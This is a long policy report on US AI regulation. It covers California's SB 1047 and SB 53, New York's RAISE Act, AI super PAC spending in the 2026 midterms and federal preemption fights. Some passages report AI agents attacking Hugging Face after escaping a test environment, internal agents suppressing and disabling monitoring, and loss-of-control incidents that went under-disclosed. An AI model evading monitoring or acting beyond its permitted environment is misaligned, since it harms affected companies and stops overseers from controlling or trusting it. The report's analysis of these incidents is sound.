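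Senior officials joined the attacks. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused effective altruists of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and one of his under secretaries called their ideology dangerous. According to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026), opponents of regulation were trying to discredit public anxiety about AI before it turned into legislation. This didn't obviously work, since hostility to AI seemed to grow after the attacks began.

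In 2023, the main accusation, reported by Politico, was that the network would protect AI companies from regulation. By 2026, it was that the network wanted too much regulation. Crozier's claim that the alarm comes from Anthropic's friends has some basis, because Jaan Tallinn both backs ControlAI and invests in Anthropic. But the Center for AI Safety's November statement against Anthropic is hard to explain if safety groups are working for the company. A weakness in Wang's theory is that shared funding, though it can help advocates spread a message, did not cause the cyberattack on Hugging Face.

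The demand for more disclosure is easier to defend, whatever the motives of the people making it. Horizon already publishes profiles of its fellows, and it could also name the donors behind the intermediary funds if they agreed. Host offices could disclose which bills each fellow worked on, a question Banks's office ignored.

Horizon has kept up its ties with the right. In August 2026 it ran a workshop on AI policy careers with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, according to Harvard University's *AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026). Horizon's July announcement listed the Department of War among its alumni's employers. In mid-September the department tweeted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Horizon's next cohort is due to start work in 2027, and it is not yet clear whether Republican offices will still want its fellows.

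## California's frontier AI law, from SB 1047 to SB 53

It is still unclear whether a Horizon fellow drafted any of the GAIN AI Act. Questions like this are easier to answer in California, where legislative staff name the outside organisations that sponsor a bill. Three nonprofits sponsored SB 53, the first frontier AI safety law in the US, enacted in 2025. It is much weaker than SB 1047, a bill that two of them had sponsored a year earlier and that the governor vetoed.

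### How outside sponsorship works

Every California bill has an author, the legislator who carries it. Many also have a sponsor, an outside organisation that helps to draft the bill. The sponsor usually brings the author an idea or a full draft, which the legislature's lawyers put into legal form. The sponsor then recruits supporters, finds witnesses for hearings and advises on amendments. Sponsors have no vote, and the author can accept amendments they dislike.

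Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, authored both SB 1047 and SB 53. In an April 2025 staff analysis, the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) named three sponsors of SB 53: Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI; Economic Security California Action, which works on inequality and corporate power; and the Secure AI Project, which concentrates on severe risks from advanced AI.

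The record of sponsorship covers the bill as a whole, so it doesn't show which clauses the sponsors wrote or which ones they lost.

### SB 1047 and the veto

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the group behind the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk. The bill covered models that took more than $100 million and more than 10^26 computing operations to train. According to Mission Local, no known model was yet as advanced as those the bill targeted.

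The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarised SB 1047's requirements in its September analysis of SB 53. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, protection against hackers and the ability to shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and take reasonable steps to prevent that. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk, required independent audits, and created a state board to set auditing standards and update which models the law covered.

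Supporters, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argued that proof of catastrophic harm might come only from a catastrophe. Companies racing to build powerful models gain from moving fast, while the public would suffer most of the harm from a disaster, so supporters wanted a legal duty that made developers take that harm into account. The leading companies had also just promised at the Seoul summit to manage severe risks, and a law would hold them to that promise if it became expensive to keep.

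Opponents thought the bill should have regulated harmful uses of AI instead, because the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee everything people will do with it. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that the bill would hurt academic research and open models, which anyone can download and modify. OpenAI said the issue should be left to the federal government. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the risks the bill addressed were "hypothetical".

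That last objection is weaker now that OpenAI's agents have broken into a real company's systems, in July 2026. But the attack caused far less than $500 million in damage, so it doesn't prove that the bill's supporters were right about catastrophe. Li's objection is harder to answer. A company that runs its own model can cut off an abusive customer, but a company that has given its model away can't, so the same duty would burden it far more.

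Wiener weakened the bill before it passed. Anthropic asked for changes in July 2024, and in August he made several of them. He dropped a proposed regulatory division, removed criminal penalties for perjury, and replaced a requirement of "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar legal standard of "reasonable care". He also limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The content and timing of the amendments are good evidence that Anthropic, a company rather than a civil society group, influenced the bill.

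Both houses passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law covering only the largest models could create "a false sense of security", since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied whether or not a system was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wanted a law based on "empirical evidence and science".

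### The expert working group

Newsom then asked three academics to lead the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models: Li, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Li had been a prominent critic of the vetoed bill, so her appointment probably made it harder for industry to dismiss the group's advice on the next one.

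Wiener went ahead with SB 53 before the group finished. By April 2025, the bill proposed only to protect whistleblowers at AI companies and start planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. The Senate Judiciary Committee received no letters of opposition in time for its hearing. The full Senate passed the bill on 28 May, according to Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), and the vote was 37–0. The unanimous vote is weak evidence of support for regulating frontier AI, because the bill did not yet require developers to publish anything about their safety practices.

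The working group published its final report on 17 June. Under the slogan "trust but verify", it recommended that developers disclose their risks and how they manage them, that they report serious incidents to the government, and that outsiders evaluate their safety practices. It also suggested protecting employees who report dangers in good faith, even when nobody has broken a law.

Three weeks later, Wiener rewrote SB 53 as a transparency bill. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, credited the working group's recommendations. The new version would require the largest developers to publish a safety protocol, report on each model they released and tell the state about critical incidents.

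The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then added more of the report's ideas. According to the committee's July analysis, its amendments would require developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model. Unlike SB 1047, the bill did not require them to have that ability. The amendments would also require annual independent audits, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow.

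The experts' report clearly affected SB 53, but the committee ignored their advice on at least one important point. They had cautioned against using company size to decide which developers to cover, because a small company can build a dangerous model, and they gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. The committee wanted to spare startups, so it limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue.

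Participants in a private discussion in 2026 claimed that SB 53's incident reporting drew partly on the International AI Safety Report. In the same analyses, committee staff quoted that report on the difficulty of regulating under uncertainty and listed its three categories of risk, but they quoted only the Californian experts when explaining the incident reporting rules. The report therefore helped frame the problem, but its influence on those rules remains unproven.

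### The September amendments

Wiener amended SB 53 again on 5 September, a week before the Assembly passed it. The amendments removed the independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. They also prevented cities and counties from making their own frontier AI rules. Developers would no longer have to publish risk assessments for models they used internally, and would send the state confidential summaries instead.

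Some smaller edits were just as important, and narrowed the incidents that developers had to report. The July version included loss of control of a model that caused death, injury or "damage to rights in money or property", but the September version covered only death or bodily injury. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, also now counted only if somebody was hurt as a result.

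Some changes made the bill stricter for industry. The September text lowered the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. It also stated explicitly that large developers must comply with their own published safety plans.

Committee staff said these amendments were meant "to address opposition concerns". Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, likewise attributed the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. The governor's office also reportedly helped shape the final text, which is plausible because Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill and could veto this one too. But the committee's analysis doesn't mention this role, and the account doesn't show which changes his staff requested or whether they were passing on requests from companies.

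Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the narrower bill. It told legislators that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed, and would stop competitors from cutting back on safety to get ahead. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to support the bill as well as a safety one, since a law that mostly required what it already did would cost it little.

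The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, jointly opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. They wanted better protection for trade secrets, 60 days to correct violations and no special whistleblower rules for AI. They also argued that the bill should cover dangerous models from small developers, and quoted the working group's warning about DeepSeek. Both sides could cite the working group's report, so it was useful in the negotiations but less decisive than either side implied.

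The list of supporters had grown from 16 names in April to 56 in September, although three of the 56 were versions of Encode's name. It included trade unions, children's groups and the University of California as well as organisations worried about catastrophic risk. This breadth may have helped the bill survive, but the bill still lost its audit requirement.

### What changed between the two bills

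Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The table compares the final version of SB 1047 with the law he signed.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Duty to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm; the state could seek damages | No duty of care; penalties for breaking the law's disclosure, reporting and compliance duties |
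| Audits | Independent audit every year | None |
| Safety plans | Protocol with required safeguards, including a full shutdown | Published plan that the company designs and must follow |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents |
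| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model; 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have allowed much larger fines than SB 53 does. For a model whose computing cost $100 million, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a repeat. The maximum for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. But SB 1047's large fines would have applied only when a model had caused serious harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, while under SB 53 the state can fine a large developer for failing to publish a document.

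Newsom's objections to SB 1047 only partly explain these differences. He criticised that bill for covering only the largest models, but SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and applies most of its duties only to companies with high revenues. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported soon after the signing that only a few models were thought to exceed the threshold. SB 53 did meet his demand for evidence, because it makes companies produce information about risks that legislators can use to decide whether stricter rules are necessary.

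If the alternative to SB 53 was no law, the sponsors achieved more than this comparison suggests. Newsom had already vetoed a stronger bill, and Congress had passed nothing similar. But nobody knows whether Newsom would have accepted SB 53 with audits, for example, so it is impossible to say how much the sponsors had to give up.

### Tracing one provision

AI developers often use their newest models internally for months before releasing them. A rule that applied only at release would miss any danger in that period, so SB 53 separately requires developers to report on internal use. Several groups influenced this clause.

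| Date | What the text required on internal use |
|---|---|
| 2024, SB 1047 | Developers could not release or use a model that posed an unreasonable risk |
| March 2025, SB 53 | Nothing |
| June 2025, expert report | Recommended oversight of internal testing as well as released models |
| July 2025, SB 53 | Developers had to publish any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| September 2025, SB 53 | Developers had to send the state a confidential summary, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |

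*SB 53* (2025) became law with the September wording. There is fairly strong evidence that the expert report affected this provision. The clause was missing in the spring and appeared within three weeks of the report, and Wiener publicly credited the working group. Committee staff quoted the report's observation that "policies that govern internal deployment are common for high-risk emerging technologies". But SB 1047 had already restricted the use of dangerous models, so the experts probably made the idea easier to pass rather than introducing it to Wiener.

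The evidence that the sponsors influenced this clause is only moderate. They helped write the bill and would have wanted developers to watch for danger before release, but no public document shows that they wrote or requested this duty.

The evidence that industry made the summaries confidential is also moderate. Committee staff attributed the September changes to opponents' concerns, and the trade associations warned in their letter that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain sensitive information. However, they wrote it after Wiener had removed the duty to publish, and they still objected to reporting every three months. The working group had advised care in disclosing specific vulnerabilities, so its report may have helped both to create the duty and to keep the results secret. The evidence that the governor's office influenced this clause is weak, because the account of its role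 doesn't mention particular provisions.

The whistleblower protections were in SB 53 before the working group finished its report, so they cannot have come from its final recommendations. The sponsors had argued in a letter to the Senate committee that existing law protected employees who reported illegal conduct but not those who reported dangers that broke no law, a gap that SB 53 partly closes.

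The September amendments narrowed the whistleblower protections by excluding contractors, so an outside specialist hired to test a company's model has none. An engineer outside the safety team who reports a dangerous but legal practice is also unprotected. Winshell (2025) criticised the late changes for this reason in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The amendments gave the trade associations, which had opposed any special protections, part of what they wanted, but the sponsors kept the remaining protections.

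### The law's first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face tested it that July. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state's lawyers say about 700 AI agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days and reached five customer datasets. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, told KQED that the attack was the "first very big example" of AI breaking out of a test environment and doing something its creator had not intended.

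Even so, Mission Local reported that the state did not consider the attack serious enough for mandatory reporting under SB 53. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, and the damage was far below the $1 billion that counts as catastrophic. The July 2025 wording, which included damage to property rights, would have been more likely to cover the attack. A late edit that attracted little attention may therefore have excluded the most important AI incident of the law's first year.

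A later incident may come closer to the law's definition. In its lawsuit, the state says OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. SB 53 requires a report if a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but only if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed one. The state must publish its first anonymised summary of incidents in 2027.

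In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). It had opposed the original bill, as *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) notes. OpenAI may have changed its mind after the attack, but it also had an interest in helping to write amendments that legislators were likely to consider anyway.

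The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that had supported the bill, has more than once publicly accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. Its February 2026 complaint concerned the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, and in September it said that the company's latest releases may also have broken the law. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so. The September allegation depends on one of SB 53's main mechanisms, which makes a company's published safety plan legally binding. This gives outsiders something specific to check, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague plan is harder to violate.

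California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, but apparently not under SB 53. He had opened a formal investigation into the attack and served a subpoena on 30 September. Xinhua describes claims under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are both much older. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, and that it admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents but publicly disclosed only 27.

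Under these older laws, Bonta can ask a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, which could hurt the company more than a fine. The unfair competition law's penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the two defendants would owe about $400,000 in total if a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major developer has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). California does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 so far.

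Much of the law's effect will depend on how officials apply it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, lists basic questions that California still has to settle, including how detailed safety plans should be and how the state should sort incident reports. Singer also helped write the working group's report. By the time *Trust but Verify* came out, one contributor had joined the state office that receives incident reports, an adviser had joined OpenAI, and Cuéllar, who had co-led the working group, was at Anthropic. Although these moves don't show that anyone's advice was biased, they show how closely connected the law's designers are to its enforcers and the companies it covers.

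### The return of SB 1047's ideas

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. In California, Newsom signed two bills in 2026 that create a system for independent checks on AI. SB 813 sets up a framework for organisations that verify the safety of models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. Neither bill restores the mandatory audits that Wiener removed from SB 53, although they could make such audits easier to introduce.

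On 18 November, Newsom's administration recommended going much further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) calls for safety standards set by the state, mandatory independent testing throughout a model's development, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors.

Only two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill that included outside audits, a shutdown requirement and a state board. His office explained the new proposals by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped from test environments, and companies' efforts to automate AI research. The incidents therefore probably changed his position more than lobbying did, although nonprofits had kept similar proposals in circulation.

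The Secure AI Project and Encode went on to co-sponsor another bill, the ASSURE Act (AB 1), according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Bauer-Kahan, who had chaired the Assembly privacy committee when it considered SB 53, introduced the bill on 7 December. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *RTFB* (2026) that it would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place". SB 27, introduced the same day, would limit how much computing power companies can devote to AI research and could let the state slow the growth of AI capabilities. Mowshowitz also supported SB 27, but said he would not have done so a year earlier.

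## New York's RAISE Act and election spending on AI

The most important changes to New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act came after the legislature had approved the bill, whereas California's legislators settled the wording of SB 53 before they passed it. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed the changes to the RAISE Act while supporters and opponents of the bill were both raising money for her re-election. Technology investors then spent more than $8 million to keep the bill's author out of Congress.

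### The bill the legislature passed

Alex Bores, a Democratic state Assembly member and former software engineer, wanted to revive some ideas from SB 1047, the bill California's governor had vetoed, according to Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*. Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act in the state Senate. The printed bill names only legislators, so the outsiders who helped are harder to identify than in California.

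The best evidence of outside involvement concerns companies. In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Bores says he gave leading AI companies an early draft in about October 2024 and another that December, and that some responded with "very substantive engagement". He says Californian venture capital groups declined to suggest edits and later paid for a campaign against the bill. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes Encode, a sponsor of both Californian bills, as a supporter of the RAISE Act, but not as a drafter.

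Bores's original plan included independent audits and whistleblower protections, but amendments removed both before the vote. His office thought state labour law already provided most of the whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which the legislature passed in June 2025, applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models. They had to publish a safety protocol and could not deploy a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. These could include events that hurt nobody but gave clear evidence that the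 risk of critical harm had increased, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model acting without a user's request.

### How Hochul rewrote it

A New York governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature passes a second bill changing it. These changes are called chapter amendments, and they give lobbyists another chance to influence a bill they failed to stop.

Two technology trade groups, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, asked Hochul to veto the RAISE Act. The American Innovators Network, backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth over $250,000 and spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the act and other bills. Tech:NYC, which represents the city's technology industry, wanted New York to follow SB 53 instead. Its president said this would create "a national standard", according to Route Fifty's *Hochul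 and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025). But more than 150 parents asked Hochul to sign the bill unchanged, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group that campaigns against large technology companies.

In early December, Hochul crossed out the whole bill and replaced it with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The sponsors negotiated some of their provisions back in, and she signed the bill on 19 December. She signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

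The table compares the bill the legislature passed with the final law. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes what each side won in the negotiations.

| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Final law | Who sought the final wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on training computing | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Hochul |
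| Smaller models trained to imitate larger ones | Covered if computing cost over $5 million | Not covered | Hochul |
| Unreasonably dangerous models | Developers may not deploy them | No ban; developers publish summaries of their risk assessments | Hochul; an industry group had argued that developers cannot foresee every harm |
| What counts as an incident | Includes evidence of increased risk, without injury | Mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic damage | Hochul |
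| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | The sponsors; Hochul had proposed 15 days |
| Safety plans | Testing described "in detail" | How the company "handles" each risk, "in detail" | The sponsors |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Hochul had proposed $1 million for every violation |
| Oversight | Attorney general and homeland security division | Attorney general and a new office that can write rules | The sponsors sought the office |

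Tech:NYC asked for overall alignment with California, so there is little evidence that it requested each of these changes. Unnamed sources in Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an ...* said the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's. Hochul therefore went further on some points than the state's technology lobby wanted.

The 72-hour deadline, which the sponsors presented as a major win, is worth less than it seems because the final law covers fewer incidents than the bill as passed. That bill would have taken effect 90 days after signature, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and its wording might well have required a report because the agents acted without a user's request. The final law defines an incident almost as California's SB 53 does, and California did not consider that attack serious enough for mandatory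 reporting. New York's new office may be the more valuable concession, because the amending law published by the New York State Senate lets the office consider additional reporting requirements without another vote.

### Did money change Hochul's mind?

Dayen, of the magazine *The American Prospect*, reported that Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. Supporters had done the same. Bores held one that raised $250,000, according to Lapowsky. Some of Dayen's sources suspected that Hochul had delayed her decision to collect money from both sides. Her spokesperson said donations had no effect on government decisions.

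A source who had seen the rewrite gave Lapowsky another explanation: "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." The super PAC, Leading the Future, released its first attack advertisement against Bores that same week, so the advertisement itself is unlikely to have prompted a complete rewrite, although the group's earlier threats against him could have. The bill also became stronger in the ten days after the advertisement appeared.

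There is better evidence that industry's public request for the Californian model mattered. Tech:NYC asked for it, Hochul proposed it, and Tech:NYC (2025) thanked her when she signed. But she also had her own reasons to copy SB 53. Large developers already had to comply with it in California, and President Trump was threatening to challenge state AI laws. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she said the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

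### Leading the Future's campaign against Bores

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation under a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). By April 2026, the group said it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million (Axios, 2026, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*).

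The super PAC Leading the Future spends through separate arms for Democrats and Republicans, and its advertisements don't always mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that its Republican arm spent about $372,000 in Texas on an advertisement that promoted Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI. Gober won the nomination. Voters learned little about AI from the advertisement, but a candidate in Gober's position would know who had paid for it.

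Bores was Leading the Future's most prominent target. He was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, where the Democratic nominee was almost certain to win in November. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, while Public First, a rival network that supports stronger AI rules, spent about $15 million on his behalf. Using federal election records, Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, puts the two networks' combined spending on Bores at $21.3 million, slightly below the sum of those figures but still about two-fifths of what they spent on all the primaries.

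Bores lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June, by 35% to 39% with 85% of votes counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Leading the Future could have made the difference in such a close race, but Lasher also had the endorsement of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, who had chosen him as his successor. Lasher campaigned on AI safety too, so the RAISE Act's author did not lose to an opponent of AI regulation. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) doubted that the result would deter future candidates from supporting AI safety.

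### The groups that want stronger rules

Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded Public First. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, works with three super PACs, one for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both parties. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the nonprofit in February 2026, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy (Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026)). Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the Public First network.

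Smaller groups joined in during the autumn. Gold (2026) reported on 7 October, in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, that Guardrails Action had written to politicians demanding that they commit to AI safety regulation or face "active, mobilized opposition". The letter arrived less than four weeks before the election, too late to affect the parties' nominations, so its main use was to extract promises. Guardrails Action also signed a letter, published by the advertising watchdog Check My Ads, against a federal AI bill.

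### The midterm results

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to figures Stan takes from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Including cryptocurrency groups, which spent most of the money, the total was $250 million. At least at first, groups favouring AI safety rules outspent opponents of regulation. By June, they had spent nearly $28 million, compared with $22 million by groups such as Leading the Future (Fortune (2026)).

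The table lists some of the contests with the clearest results. Most of its figures come from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). The Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, while the Guardrails Alliance describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger AI rules.

| Contest | AI groups' spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, primary | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Bores; Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
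| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham, Republican | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, Republican, in her primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans, Republican | Evans lost |
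| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques, Republican, in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, Republican, in his primary | Ricketts won |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers, Republican | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins, Republican | Collins lost |

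Public First did somewhat better than Leading the Future in these November races, but there were too few races to judge either strategy. Most Republicans whom either side backed in the closest races lost. Their losses probably had more to do with party than with AI, because Democrats won control of Congress that night. According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), voter anger about data centres, the large computing facilities that AI companies use, also helped Democrats.

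Overall win rates would be even less informative. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how the cryptocurrency network Fairshake, a model for the AI groups, raised its win rate by giving to candidates who were likely to win anyway. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future likewise spent most of its roughly $10 million for the general election on safe seats.

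### Votes in Congress and behaviour on the campaign trail

There is little sign so far that this spending changed votes on AI bills. Most of the newly elected members take their seats in January 2027, so they have had no chance to vote on one. A sitting member who changed position to avoid an expensive attack would have good reason to give another explanation. White argues that much of Fairshake's power in Congress came from members' fear of being attacked, which its defeats have reduced. The same may be true of Leading the Future, which ended the campaign with just over $20 million.

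Candidates' behaviour is easier to observe, and it changed, though often not in the direction Leading the Future wanted. In February, more Democrats were making AI regulation central to their campaigns (Axios' *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns* (2026)). Public First Action was pressing candidates to state their positions around then, but a Democratic strategist credited the trend partly to parents' concerns. Bores said he had not entered the race "to make a point about AI" (NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*), and the attacks on him did more than his own plans to make AI the subject of the contest.

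The super PACs also changed their behaviour. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that this was a response to public hostility to AI. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, even though his company's president was one of the largest donors.

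### Corporate money on both sides

One objection to Public First is that it, too, depends on an AI company. Anthropic would have to follow the rules the network supports, but so would its competitors, and rules close to Anthropic's existing practices, like much of SB 53, could burden them more. The condition on Anthropic's gift only partly addresses this concern, because money that pays for a nonprofit's staff and lobbying can free other donations for elections.

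Carson replies that Public First Action has also received donations from employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The public can't check this because the nonprofit does not disclose its donors. Horizon's philanthropic funding raised a similar problem, but none of its known major funders was an AI developer.

Public First spent its largest sum on the author of a bill that Anthropic had criticised. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that some of the RAISE Act's key definitions were "overly broad/unclear" (Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*). This makes it less likely that the network simply follows Anthropic's preferences on every clause. The two networks also agree on more than their advertisements suggest. Both accept some AI rules, including protections for children, and they differ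 most over whether a federal standard should displace state laws such as New York's.

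## The US Congress, state AI laws and frontier AI bills

In 2025, Congress first voted on whether to displace state AI laws, the question that most divides the two super PAC networks. House Republicans wanted to stop states from enforcing almost any AI law for ten years and offered no federal rules in return. The Senate rejected this 99 to 1. Supporters of preemption have since had to offer federal safety rules in exchange, and the main bills of late 2026 would leave stronger state laws in force.

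### The ten-year ban

On 11 May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year ban to a budget bill. It would have stopped state and local governments from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. It mainly exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. Because the ban applied to enforcement, it would also have suspended laws already in force.

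The idea came partly from civil society. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a "learning period" moratorium in 2024, and large technology companies reportedly lobbied for the ban a year later. No public record shows who wrote the committee's wording.

A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But every provision in a budget bill must affect federal spending or revenue. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on broadband funding. Under his final version, states would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws to get a share of a new $500 million fund.

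The House had already passed the bill by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she had not known about the ban and would have voted no, which would have defeated the bill.

### How the ban lost

Opponents organised within days. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress on 16 May, and about 140 organisations did the same three days later. In June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states also sent a letter, as did 17 Republican governors.

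With all 47 Democrats and their allies against the ban, four Republican senators could remove it. Josh Hawley and a few others were already opposed, so Cruz needed Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. The ban threatened her state's 2024 law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices.

On 29 June, Cruz and Blackburn agreed to cut the ban to five years and exempt laws on subjects such as child safety and the use of people's voices and likenesses. However, the exemption covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, so companies could still have challenged these laws in court. Child-safety groups and conservative activists attacked the compromise, and Blackburn abandoned it the next day. She said the ban could let technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives".

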